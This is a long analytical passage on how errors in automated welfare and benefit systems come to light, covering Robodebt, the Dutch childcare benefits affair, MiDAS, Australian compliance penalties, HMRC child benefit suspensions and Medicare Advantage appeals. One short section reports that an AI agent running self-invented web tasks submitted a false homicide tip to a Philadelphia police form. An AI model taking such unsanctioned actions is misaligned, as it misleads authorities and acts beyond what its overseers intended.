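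The department's lawyers could find no legal error in the rulings, which was a respectable reason not to appeal. But the department then had no good reason to continue the practice the rulings had rejected. It also failed to mention Carney's decision in later cases, although its duty to litigate fairly required it to. A recommendation from May 2018 suggests one reason for its caution. It advised against challenging a ruling because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. Other officials saw a danger in not appealing. The Goulburn Post quotes an internal email which said that leaving a "zero-debt" ruling unappealed would "open up Pandora's box".

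The department could easily afford to lose individual cases without publicity. If the debts in the 431 cases averaged A$2,200, cancelling all of them cost about A$950,000, compared with A$1.75 billion in demands. A published defeat at the second tier could have put the rest of that money at risk. The tribunal made 545 decisions about averaging, or about one for every 1,450 debts, so correcting the debt in every case would still have left nearly everyone's debt in place.

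Some officials said they had too much to read. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, told the royal commission that she had not read Carney's ruling. According to The New Daily, she said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person a year, which is feasible, although most of those people had other jobs to do.

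By April 2017 Bundy had sent the department's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, a document summarising the tribunal's cases about the online debt system. An update in May included Carney's ruling and noted that there were no grounds to appeal it. The important case had already been picked out of the 13,000, so the officials didn't need to read them all. The royal commission found that neither Bundy nor Musolino then checked whether the rest of the scheme was lawful, as the ruling required.

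Carney learned in September 2017 that the government would not renew his term. The royal commissioner thought there was too little evidence to infer that officials had dropped him to avoid scrutiny. Carney says he was pleased, because leaving freed him to criticise the scheme in public. His article of April 2018 helped persuade staff at Social Services to ask an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, for advice. The firm's draft advice, which arrived that August, found that averaging was not permitted. The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

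### The Ombudsman's investigation

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry into Robodebt in early 2017 on the office's own initiative. The investigators examined the whole scheme and rightly asked what legal basis the departments had for averaging, which they would have learned from the 2014 advice.

Social Services left that advice out of its first reply. In the meantime it had obtained a new opinion from one of the lawyers who had written the old one, this time supporting averaging as a "last resort". The royal commission thought the new opinion was wrong and had been influenced by pressure from a colleague. When the Ombudsman's office asked again, the department sent both documents and said, incorrectly, that Human Services had since adjusted its plans to meet the earlier concerns.

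The head of Social Services then signed a letter assuring the Ombudsman that the scheme complied with the law. He had not seen the 2014 advice and did not ask about the legal basis. The Ombudsman gave the assurance substantial weight and published the letter with the office's report in April 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the report found the scheme consistent with the law, but the royal commission thought ministers and officials read more into the report than it contained. Both departments cited the report whenever critics questioned the scheme's legality again.

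Human Services had also hired the accounting firm PwC in 2017 to help fix the programme. PwC nearly finished a critical report, but the royal commission concluded that the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, decided not to receive it. Her successor, Renée Leon, asked about Carney's ruling in a March 2018 email that included the words "Did we make an error?", and Musolino told her no.

Litigation and better legal advice ended the scheme. In September 2019, while a test case backed by Victoria Legal Aid was before the Federal Court, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that parts of the averaging method were unlawful. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that in 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled debts based on averages.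 The November announcement came about five years after the first legal advice, and two years and eight months after Carney's first ruling.

The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in March 2026. It found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the 2015 Cabinet proposal. It found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, partly by omitting the 2014 advice from the first reply. It cleared the other four, among them Morrison, Campbell and Musolino, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because their key admissions to the investigation are not admissible in a criminal trial and the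 remaining evidence was insufficient.

Deliberate concealment explains much of Robodebt, but probably not all of it. Nobody needed to hide the tribunal's rulings, because the ordinary rules already kept them private. The law that created the tribunal's successor requires the new tribunal to publish decisions with significant legal conclusions and to tell ministers about systematic problems. It also lets the tribunal compel agencies to attend hearings. Kyrou thinks these powers would have led the tribunal to act on Robodebt by March 2017, but he concedes that an agency could still avoid a guiding decision by settling the case. The tribunal also can't report a pattern unless enough people appeal for it to see one.

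### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Publishing rulings would not have protected the Dutch parents, because for years they lost in public cases that reached the country's highest general administrative court.

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents an advance towards childcare and settles the exact amount later. Parents must pay part of the cost themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance. For example, if childcare cost €12,000 and the allowance covered €10,000, a mother who could document only €1,800 of her €2,000 share had to repay the full €10,000. The authority often reclaimed several years at once, so demands for tens of thousands of euros were common. Parents whom it also labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence could not get an ordinary repayment plan.

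From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning risk model to score applications, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that one of the model's risk factors was whether an applicant held Dutch nationality, and that officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority also ran group investigations, in which it stopped payments to hundreds of families because it suspected the childminding agency they used. The model was therefore only one of the ways people came under scrutiny, and the ruinous harm came from a legal rule that officials then applied to them.

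The Council of State, the court that heard the final appeals, accepted the tax authority's view that the statute left no room for partial recovery. Lower courts mostly followed the Council, as they are expected to, so each defeat made the next parent's case look weaker. In October 2019, the Council reversed its position and held that the authority could reclaim an amount in proportion to the shortfall, although the relevant wording of the statute had not changed. In a 2021 review of its own conduct, it acknowledged that it had kept to its strict interpretation for too long.

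The tax authority received credible warnings in the meantime. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, began challenging the group stoppages on behalf of parents in 2014. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly in one of these cases and should compensate the families. Her memo did not become public until 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on 232 of the families and also recommended compensation, but the authority did not follow this advice at the time.

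Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, and reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL finally forced the government to deal with the problem by repeatedly demanding documents. Meanwhile, the court reversed its position, about five years after González Pérez had taken up the cases. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed legislators and judges as well as the tax authority. The government resigned a month later. The compensation scheme has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

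### Michigan's fraud findings and Arkansas's care hours

In 2013 the American state of Michigan introduced MiDAS, a system for detecting unemployment insurance fraud. MiDAS accused more than 40,000 people of fraud over two years without any human involvement, according to *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026). The state demanded the supposed overpayment back plus a 400 per cent penalty, so someone accused of wrongly collecting $1,500 owed $7,500. More than a thousand of those accused declared bankruptcy.

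MiDAS looked for differences between what claimants and their employers had reported, which can have innocent causes such as a late payslip or a misunderstood form. The federal appeals court's opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019) describes how, according to the claimants who sued, the system turned a difference into a finding of fraud. It sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether she had intentionally given false information. If she did not answer within ten days, the system treated her as having committed fraud. The claimants also said that the software sometimes spread a worker's uneven earnings evenly over a period, much as Robodebt did.

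Many people never saw the questionnaire. The agency posted it to their online benefit accounts, which they had little reason to check once they were back at work and no longer claiming. Some found out only when the state seized their tax refunds or wages. This delay also mattered in court, because Michigan gives people a short time to notify the state of a claim against it. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that this period began with the seizure, not the notice. Otherwise, people could have lost their right to sue before they knew anything had happened.

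Gilman reports that an audit found 93 per cent of the accusations to be wrong. That figure comes from the first reviews, which covered about 22,000 cases. After the agency had reviewed all of the roughly 40,000 cases that MiDAS had decided alone, the figure was 85 per cent, according to a 2018 article by Robert Charette in *IEEE Spectrum*. The agency also reviewed some 22,600 cases in which staff had played a part, and 44 per cent of those were wrong. Staff may have received different sorts of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how many errors they caught, but the 44 per cent does show that involving a person was far from enough to prevent errors.

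Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015, and later that year the agency stopped letting the software make fraud findings by itself. This was quick compared with the other scandals, but MiDAS had already produced tens of thousands of accusations. People seeking damages had to wait until 2022 for the state to agree to a $20 million settlement.

In Arkansas, too, it took litigation to expose the errors, and the lawyers first needed clients who had noticed that their care had been cut. In 2016 the state's human services department replaced nurses' judgement of how much home care disabled people needed with an algorithm. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) reports that nearly half of recipients were worse off, and that the system cut one amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". A woman with cerebral palsy lost 24 of her 56 weekly hours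 of care, according to a 2018 report in *The Verge*. Her lawyers found that the software had handled her condition incorrectly, an error that affected hundreds of people. Under cross-examination, the agency and its partners admitted that they had missed errors the claimants' side had found, and that in many instances they lacked the expertise to find them. Federal and state courts ruled against the agency in stages, and a state judge struck down the rule behind the algorithm in May 2018, about two years after the first complaints.

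| Scandal | Volume | Loss per person | First correct warning | What ended it | Time from warning to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 794,000 debts, 526,000 people | About A$3,300 demanded | Government lawyers, 2014 | Test case and Solicitor-General's advice, 2019 | Five years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | More than 40,000 recognised victims | Often tens of thousands of euros | Parents' lawyer, 2014 | Pressure from MPs and reporters; court reversal, 2019 | Five years |
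| MiDAS | More than 40,000 accusations | Supposed overpayment plus four times as much | Claimants' federal lawsuit, April 2015, at the latest | Agency stopped fully automatic findings, 2015 | Under a year |
| Arkansas home care | Nearly half of recipients | Hours of care; 24 a week in one case | Claimants and their lawyers, 2016 | Court rulings, 2016 to 2018 | About two years |

### Errors that never reach an inquiry

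Governments hold inquiries into errors that have already surfaced, usually after years of pressure, so the four scandals share features that may be rare among automated errors. Three involved demands for money or accusations of fraud, and the fourth took away care that people depended on every day. Such losses are harder to overlook than underpayments. Carney describes another Australian error that went undetected from 2004 to 2020, in which the welfare agency divided wages incorrectly between benefit periods, causing small overpayments and underpayments. Even a serious error may not lead to a full inquiry if few people lose their payments for good. Australia's unlawful cancellation of job-seekers' benefits, for example, led only to reports by the Ombudsman and consultants.

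Suppose 100 benefit systems each contain a serious error. Agencies fix 30 of them within weeks, nobody ever notices 60, and the remaining ten turn into scandals. A researcher who read all ten inquiry reports would find ignored warnings in nearly every one and might conclude that agencies habitually ignore warnings. But the sample would exclude the 30 agencies that listened and the 60 that received no warning. The ten reports could read exactly the same if agencies had quickly fixed 85 of the errors and only five had gone unnoticed.

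The same problem affects inquiries' explanations. Investigators work from emails, legal advice and testimony, so they are good at establishing who knew about an error and kept quiet. There are many such people in the Robodebt evidence because lawyers, tribunal members and a compliance officer had put their objections in writing. If no one had questioned averaging, Wilson would have had nothing to leave out of her reply to the Ombudsman.

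## Smaller errors: what was caught quickly and what was not

Errors too small for a public inquiry often still appear in an ombudsman's report, an auditor's investigation or a department's list of software faults. These records usually give dates, so we can compare how long errors lasted before somebody noticed them. In Australia, software unlawfully cancelled job seekers' benefits for 17 months before anyone saw a problem. In Britain, the tax authority wrongly suspended child benefit for thousands of families, but was changing its procedure about three months after the suspensions began.

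### One word in an Australian statute

Australians on unemployment benefits must meet "mutual obligations", such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. Since July 2018 a set of rules called the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised people who don't. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia, which pays the benefits, decides whether to cut or cancel them.

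The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains how the penalties build up. Someone who misses an obligation without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits and two reviews of whether she can meet her obligations, she enters the "penalty zone". Her next failure costs her a week's benefit, and the one after that costs two weeks. A third ends her payments, and she has to wait four weeks and apply again. At the full rates for 2025, four weeks of the main unemployment payment came to at least A$1,430.

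Until April 2022, the law required the department to cancel the payment if she had no reasonable excuse for the third failure. An officer at Services Australia considered her excuse and, if it was not reasonable, recorded the failure on the computer system, which then cancelled the payment automatically.

An amendment that took effect on 8 April 2022 changed "must" to "may". Officers now also had to consider whether cancelling the payment was appropriate in the person's circumstances. The notes accompanying the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. Neither agency changed the software or its instructions to staff. Officers went on recording failures, and the software went on cancelling payments without anyone considering whether cancellation was appropriate.

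DEWR's *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025) puts the result at 985 cancellations affecting 964 people. Some of them would probably have lost their payments under a lawful process too, because an officer who considered their circumstances could still have cancelled. Others may have lost little because they had already found work. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) lists this among the factors the department will consider when awarding compensation.

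The mistake arose from ordinary misunderstandings. DEWR's policy staff assumed that the department's lawyers knew how much of the process was automatic, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the new wording. The lawyers later said they had never designed the wording to support automated decisions. The department believed it was only bringing the law into line with existing practice. In April 2021 Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to discuss this and its other questions. The agencies met within days. DEWR wrote afterwards that it expected no change to processes, and the Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

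### Checks against the wrong rule

Both agencies ran quality checks throughout this period. DEWR tested its software before each release to make sure the code followed the department's business rules. Services Australia had a system for finding decisions that lacked support in legislation, policy or staff instructions. But its staff believed the policy reflected the law, so a cancellation that followed the policy looked correct.

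The software matched the policy, but both left out a step that the law required, so a test comparing the two would have found no fault. The agencies could have checked all 985 cancellations against the policy and reported no errors, although every one lacked the required step. A random-sample audit would also have missed the problem unless the auditors went back to the statute.

The job seekers were also badly placed to find the error. Anyone whose benefit stops will notice, and A$1,430 is enough to justify an appeal, but this claimant had in fact missed an appointment, and an officer had rejected her excuse. To recognise the error, she would have needed to know that Parliament had changed a single word in section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act. There was little pattern for anyone else to see, because the system made only about 36 of these cancellations a month, while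 the country's main employment programme had a caseload of roughly 700,000.

Outside lawyers found the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on another matter. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice about the problem and received a draft in March 2024, but did not stop the cancellations until 4 July. The Ombudsman thought it unclear whether the department should have acted as soon as it heard of the risk, but was sure that the department knew enough to act by March. If the cancellations came at an even pace, about 350 of the 985 happened after the lawyers' warning. Another 45 people lost payments automatically after the July pause, under a neighbouring provision that DEWR did not suspend until September.

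DEWR made no public announcement in July. It briefed the Ombudsman's office in late November 2024 and published a short note with its quarterly statistics the next day. Power to Persuade's *The TCF is a serious failure of public administration* says many details came out through press reports and a freedom of information request before the department's head gave the first official account in February 2025. In March DEWR paused several more penalties. ACOSS (2025), a national welfare advocacy group, said the newly disclosed failures affected more than 10,000 people.

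The accounting firm Deloitte then carried out the kind of test that had been missing. According to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025), Deloitte mainly examined whether the rules in the code could be traced back to the law and policies behind them. It concluded in June 2025 that it could give no assurance about the decisions the system was producing.

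Compensation has taken even longer than detection. DEWR says it is sending invitations to claim in batches from October 2026, more than four years after the first unlawful cancellations. It restarted two of the paused penalties on 26 October. The department's head, Duggan, said in the August 2026 *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that cancellations for persistent failures would stay on hold until about early 2027, while the agencies added a human decision to the process.

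### The software faults in the same system

DEWR's checks did find a different kind of error. The framework's software had at least five ordinary faults, in which the code did something the policy did not intend. The timeline below shows them alongside the error over "must" and "may".

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | The framework starts with two faults already in its software |
| April 2020 | IT staff notice the first fault, which keeps people in the penalty zone too long, but misjudge it |
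| June 2021 | Staff find a second fault with the same effect, which followed a policy change in December 2020 |
| April 2022 | "Must" becomes "may", and automatic cancellations continue |
| July 2023 | Routine checks show that the first two faults have caused wrong penalties; they affected 1,165 people |
| August–September 2023 | DEWR repairs both faults and creates a third in the process |
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers question the automatic cancellations |
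| February 2024 | Routine checks find the third fault, which affected 73 people; DEWR repairs it in April |
| May 2024 | Staff find a fourth fault, present since 2018, which put 88 people in the penalty zone too early; DEWR repairs it in June |
| July 2024 | DEWR stops the cancellations for persistent failures |
| September 2024 | DEWR finds a fifth fault, which gave people two days too few to get back in touch before their payments ended |

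The first four faults affected 1,326 people. By February 2025 DEWR had repaid about 1,280 of them a total of A$1,233,527, or roughly A$960 each. Their losses were of the same order as those of the 964, but the department could find their cases on its own because the software did not follow a written rule that staff accepted.

Even so, the checks could be very slow. IT staff first noticed the penalty zone fault in 2020 but mischaracterised it, which DEWR says was because the government had suspended mutual obligations during the pandemic. It took three more years for anyone to see that the fault was costing people money. The fault affecting 88 people lasted almost six years. DEWR found the one affecting 73 people within about six months, probably because staff had just repaired that part of the system and were paying attention to it.

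### Child benefit and the flight home through Dublin

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. A parent who claims for a newborn may not hear from HMRC again until the child turns 16. If the family moves abroad without telling HMRC, the payments can continue for years, and nobody has a reason to complain.

HMRC decided to use airline data held by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to look for these families. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what followed. In a 2024 pilot, the Home Office searched a random sample of 200,000 claimants for those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC knew the data had gaps. For instance, the data recorded a passenger's intention to fly, so someone who cancelled a trip at the last minute could appear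 to have left.

Experienced staff therefore checked the payroll records of the 4,183 people under investigation. Someone still paid by a British employer has probably not emigrated, so the staff removed 527 people from the investigation. HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656, immediately suspended their payments and asked for proof of residence. It found 61 per cent of them ineligible, a better result than its other child benefit checks produced.

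Three things changed when HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025. HMRC dropped the payroll check at the start because experienced staff were not available and it considered the check too complicated for temporary staff. It sent people who had travelled to European countries a 14-page form with more than 70 questions. The Home Office also searched five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC had not planned and discovered only after the expansion had begun. Operational and policy staff had agreed the first two changes at a workshop in May. No single senior official was responsible for the scheme.

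HMRC says that its staff, not software, suspended the payments. But the staff usually had little information beyond the data match, so the match largely determined who lost money.

By the end of October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries under the expanded scheme. The auditors count 38 per cent of these claimants as ineligible, compared with 54 per cent of the people investigated in the pilot. Another 59 per cent, or 14,156 people, either proved that they were eligible or passed a payroll check that HMRC brought back later. The payroll check cleared 5,327 of them. If HMRC had run this check first, as it did in the pilot, more than a fifth of the families investigated would never have lost a payment.

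These percentages are uncertain. HMRC started to accept confirmation by telephone, so it may have cleared some people who did live abroad. It also ended payments to people who never replied, some of whom may have been UK residents who missed the letter or gave up on the form.

For most eligible families the loss was temporary. Child benefit in 2026–27 is £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. At those rates, a family with two children that went eight weeks without payment would be about £360 short until HMRC paid the arrears.

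### Why the child benefit error came to light

The families lost the whole payment at once, and they needed no legal knowledge to see that the reason in the letter was false. *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*, from the Belfast news outlet The Detail, describes a mother in the city, whom it calls Maria, who was told she had moved to Italy. She had flown there for a short break and come home through Dublin, as many people in Northern Ireland do because Dublin's airport has cheaper and more frequent flights. There are no British passport checks at the land border, so the Home Office had no record of her return.

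The same route caught out many families in Northern Ireland, which made the cause easy to work out and explain. One member of Parliament was representing 14 of them. But only around 800 of the 23,794 enquiries, about 3 per cent, concerned people living in Northern Ireland, so they cannot have made most of the calls HMRC received. The press soon reported similar cases elsewhere. Simon Pilbrow, who works at a Tesco supermarket, had flown from Heathrow to Vienna and back for a five-day holiday in 2023. Two years later, HMRC told him that it had no record of his return. HMRC would probably not have written to him if it had checked payroll records.

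From HMRC's call figures, it seems somebody could have noticed the problem earlier. In the week beginning 18 August, when the scheme was still small, HMRC took 102 calls, or about nine for every hundred open enquiries. In the week of 13 October it took 2,156, or about 13 per hundred. The number of calls rose about twentyfold, while the rate rose by less than half. HMRC realised around mid-October that it had a problem, when the calls became numerous and reporters and MPs took an interest. Any scheme of this sort would get some calls, so the August rate didn't prove that anything was wrong, but it was a reason to look at a few dozen cases.

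Formal complaints did not help reveal the errors. HMRC tracked complaints about child benefit as a whole, and these did not increase. By April 2026 it had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, though more than 14,000 eligible people had gone through the process. An official judging the scheme by complaints and compensation claims would have thought it was going well.

Within two to four weeks of recognising the problem, HMRC restored a simpler payroll check, let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, apologised, and gave them more time to reply. It stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October, but it had already opened about 9,800, roughly two-fifths of the total, in the weeks of 13 and 20 October alone. It had closed 76 per cent of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93 per cent by the end of December. When the scheme restarted in March 2026, HMRC began with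 50 new enquiries a week and gave people a month to answer before it suspended anything.

HMRC had a sound reason for trying. It estimates that the enquiries opened under the expanded scheme saved £60 million, mostly by ending payments to people who were not entitled to them. The National Audit Office urged HMRC to keep experimenting with data, but to manage the risks better.

### Small amounts over many years

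Payments that are slightly wrong for years attract much less attention than payments that stop. In Carney's Australian example, the welfare agency divided wages incorrectly between benefit periods from 2004 to 2020, an error that is hard to spot even on paper.

Under the simplified rule used earlier for Robodebt, a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. Suppose a cleaner earns A$80 from one employer, all of it in the first fortnight, and A$200 from another in the second. She should lose nothing in the first fortnight and A$50 in the second. If the payslip for A$80 covers parts of both fortnights and the agency splits it evenly, the agency counts A$40 in the first fortnight and A$240 in the second. It then reduces her benefit by A$70, which is A$20 too much.

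If she had done the A$80 of work in the second fortnight, the same split would have left her A$20 better off. She would need her shift records and the benefit formula to discover either mistake. Across many claimants, the gains and losses partly cancel out, so total spending may hardly change. An auditor who looks only at the total would then have little reason to investigate.

The errors in the Canadian veterans' pensions described earlier were all underpayments, so the losses did add up. But no veteran's pension stopped, and each month's payment looked much like the last.

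### A false tip from an AI agent

An AI agent can also make small errors in places where nobody expects it to be. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and indicated that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The website's records show the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, and called the two-month delay in detecting and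 reporting it "unacceptable". The error apparently did no harm, and it did not affect anyone's entitlement. But because the tip was filtered out, detectives had no reason to ask where it came from.

### What went with fast detection

The table puts the cases together. It counts detection from the start of the error, and correction from the moment when somebody recognised it.

| Case | People affected | Loss per person | Who found it | Time to detection | Time to correction |
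|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: "must" became "may" | 964 | Four weeks' benefit, at least A$1,430 at full 2025 rates | Outside lawyers advising on another matter | 17 months | Ten months to stop; compensation invitations after three years |
| Australia: too long in the penalty zone (two faults) | 1,165 | About A$960 on average across the first four faults | The department's IT staff, then its routine checks | 21 months to notice the first fault; five years to see the harm | One to two months for the software after the harm was clear |
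| Australia: fault created by the repair | 73 | As above | The department's routine checks | About six months | Two months |
| Australia: penalty zone too early | 88 | As above | Compliance and IT staff | Almost six years | About one month |
| Britain: child benefit suspensions | 14,156 eligible people | £27.05 a week for one child, later repaid | Claimants, MPs and reporters | About ten weeks | Two to four weeks for the process; most payments by the end of 2025 |
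| Australia: wages split between benefit periods | Potentially anyone whose payslip covered two periods | Small, in either direction | Unclear | 16 years | Unclear |
| Canada: veterans' pensions | More than 270,000 | About C$600 over seven years | Ombudsman's staff, for the arrears | Up to seven years for new payments | Back pay announced in 2018 |
| Philadelphia: false tip | None known | None | Anthropic | Up to 81 days | Site had already treated it as spam |

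The size of the loss does not explain very well which errors were caught first. A job seeker who lost four weeks' benefit was worse off than most of the child benefit families, yet her case took much longer to come to light. Both lost a whole payment suddenly, so suddenness doesn't explain the difference either. The clearest difference is that the families could tell at once that HMRC was mistaken, while the job seeker would have had to read the statute to know. Hardly anyone outside the department could have noticed the Australian fault that affected 73 people, but the department found it within months because it was already checking that part of the system.

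Seven benefit errors are far too few to establish any of this, and four of them come from one Australian system. If a coin toss decided whether each error had some feature unrelated to detection, that feature would have a 2 in 128 chance of perfectly separating, in either direction, the two errors found within about six months from the other five. But a researcher who tried twenty such features would have a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one perfect match. The British case also differs from the rest in its country, its agency and the press that covered it, and any of these could look like an explanation.

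The detection times are probably too short as well, because the table includes only errors that somebody has found. A fault that began in 2022 appears only if somebody found it within about four years.

Comparing the 2025 suspensions with those in HMRC's own 2024 pilot avoids some of these problems. During the pilot, HMRC suspended payments to 1,411 people who turned out to be eligible. Like the families affected in 2025, they lost their money suddenly because of airline data, and they knew they had not emigrated. HMRC nevertheless judged the pilot a success, and the problem with Northern Ireland went undetected. The pilot averaged about 85 enquiries a week, compared with more than 5,000 in the busiest week of 2025. This suggests that volume partly explains the quick response in 2025, though the later families also faced a longer form and had no payroll check to protect them.

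## What appeal and complaint figures show

Unlike a collection of known errors, appeal figures cover all of a system's decisions, including those nobody has rechecked, so they at least measure how many go uncontested. They are easy to misread, though, because a high reversal rate can come from a system that makes few mistakes or many.

### Medicare Advantage in 2024

Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the American health programme mainly for people over 65. Before an insurer will pay for expensive care, such as chemotherapy or a stay in a nursing facility, the patient's doctor usually has to request approval, or "prior authorisation". *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, puts the total at 52.8 million. Insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests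 (7.7 per cent). A partial refusal might mean approving ten of 14 requested therapy sessions.

Patients and doctors appealed about 470,000 of these denials (11.5 per cent) and did not appeal the other 3.6 million. Insurers at least partly reversed about 380,000 of the appealed denials (80.7 per cent), or about 9 per cent of all the denials.

These decisions are only partly automated. Insurers use artificial intelligence to review some requests, and KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the median response time in 2025 was about a day, probably in part because of this technology. Insurers don't have to say which denials came from software, so the totals combine those with denials that doctors and nurses decided themselves.

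That second analysis, from August 2026, covers the largest insurers in three markets and leaves out prescription drugs. In Medicare Advantage, insurers denied 12 per cent of non-urgent requests in 2025 and reversed 67 per cent of the denials that people appealed. The figures were 14 and 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 18 and 43 per cent on the federal insurance marketplace.

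The drop from 80.7 to 67 per cent in Medicare Advantage may not be a real decline. KFF weighted the 2025 average by enrolment, so Kaiser Permanente, whose members seldom appeal and which reversed only 40 per cent of appealed denials, lowers it more than it would if every appeal counted equally. The markets are also hard to compare. In Medicare Advantage, a denial that the insurer upholds on appeal goes automatically to an outside reviewer, and federal inspectors have suggested that this makes insurers review the first appeal more carefully. Because insurers could publish percentages without the underlying counts, outsiders can't work out how many denials went unappealed in the other two markets.

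### How many of the other denials were wrong

The 80.7 per cent reversal rate may not hold for the 3.6 million denials that were not appealed, because the appealed cases differ from the rest. If it did hold, another 2.9 million denials would have been wrong. Doctors have more reason to spend an hour on an appeal when they know that a request meets the insurer's rules than when they are unsure. They also send in documents on appeal that they left out the first time, which KFF notes could explain some reversals. In those cases the first refusal was reasonable on the evidence the insurer had, although the patient still waited for care she was entitled to.

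Let a be the share of denials that people appeal, r the reversal rate, and u the unknown share of unappealed denials that are wrong. If every reversal corrects a mistake and every upheld denial is right, the share of all denials that are wrong is

e = a × r + (1 − a) × u = 0.093 + 0.885 × u.

Since u could be anything from 0 to 1, e could be anything from 9 to 98 per cent.

| If this share of unappealed denials is wrong | Wrong denials in total | Share of all denials |
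|---|---|---|
| None | 380,000 | 9% |
| A quarter | 1.3 million | 31% |
| The same share as among the appealed | 3.3 million | 81% |
| All | 4.0 million | 98% |

Both extremes are implausible, but the appeal figures alone don't exclude them. If people appeal their stronger cases, the unappealed denials should be wrong no more often than the appealed ones, which lowers the ceiling to 81 per cent. Figures from traditional Medicare, the government-run version, give this some support. In 2022, people there appealed 1.5 per cent of denials for certain medical equipment and won 63.9 per cent of those appeals. For ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6 per cent and won 26.3 per cent. This fits the idea that when appeals are rare, people appeal only the best cases, although the two services also differ in other ways.

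Kaiser Permanente doesn't fit this pattern. Its members appealed only 1.6 per cent of denials in 2024, the lowest share of any large insurer, and had the lowest success rate, 51 per cent. Kaiser runs its own hospitals, so its doctors may settle the stronger cases before an appeal. On these figures, anywhere from under 1 per cent to over 99 per cent of its denials could have been wrong, a wider range than the national one. Any insurer that discouraged appeals would widen its range in the same way and have fewer proven errors to explain.

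The rise in appeals over time helps a little in estimating the minimum share of denials that are wrong. People appealed 7.5 per cent of Medicare Advantage denials in 2019 and 11.5 per cent in 2024, and insurers reversed more than 80 per cent of those appealed in every year of that period. If the reversal rate was as high as 85 per cent in 2019, then out of every 1,000 denials, 75 appeals brought 64 reversals that year, and 115 appeals brought 93 in 2024. The extra 40 appeals produced 29 reversals, a success rate of 73 per cent, so people had evidently been leaving good cases unappealed. If another 40 appeals succeeded at the same rate, at least 12 per cent of denials would be wrong instead of 9. This assumes that insurers were denying similar sorts of request in both years, and there's no reason to apply the same success rate to the remaining 845 denials. To learn about those, somebody has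 to re-examine denials that nobody appealed, as federal inspectors have done.

### British disability benefits

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps people in England and Wales with the extra costs of a long-term disability. A health professional assesses most claimants and an official at the Department for Work and Pensions decides the claim, so software plays a much smaller part than in Universal Credit. A claimant who disagrees with the decision must first ask the department to reconsider and can then appeal to an independent tribunal.

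DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows 3.6 million initial decisions made between 2021 and 2025. Claimants asked for reconsideration of 20 per cent of them and appealed 7 per cent to the tribunal. By March 2026, the tribunal had overturned 3 per cent of all the initial decisions. It found for the claimant in 65 per cent of the cases it decided at a hearing. Neither the 3 per cent nor the 65 per cent shows whether the initial decisions were sound.

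The 3 per cent also leaves out corrections made earlier in the process. The department changed the award in 16 per cent of completed reconsiderations, or about 3 per cent of all decisions. It conceded roughly another 1 per cent after the claimant appealed but before the hearing. These corrections bring the share of decisions changed to about 7 per cent.

At least half of the completed reconsiderations ended with neither a changed award nor an appeal. These claimants had disagreed with the decision and said so. Some may have accepted the department's explanation the second time, but given how often the tribunal sides with claimants who appeal, others probably dropped cases they could have won.

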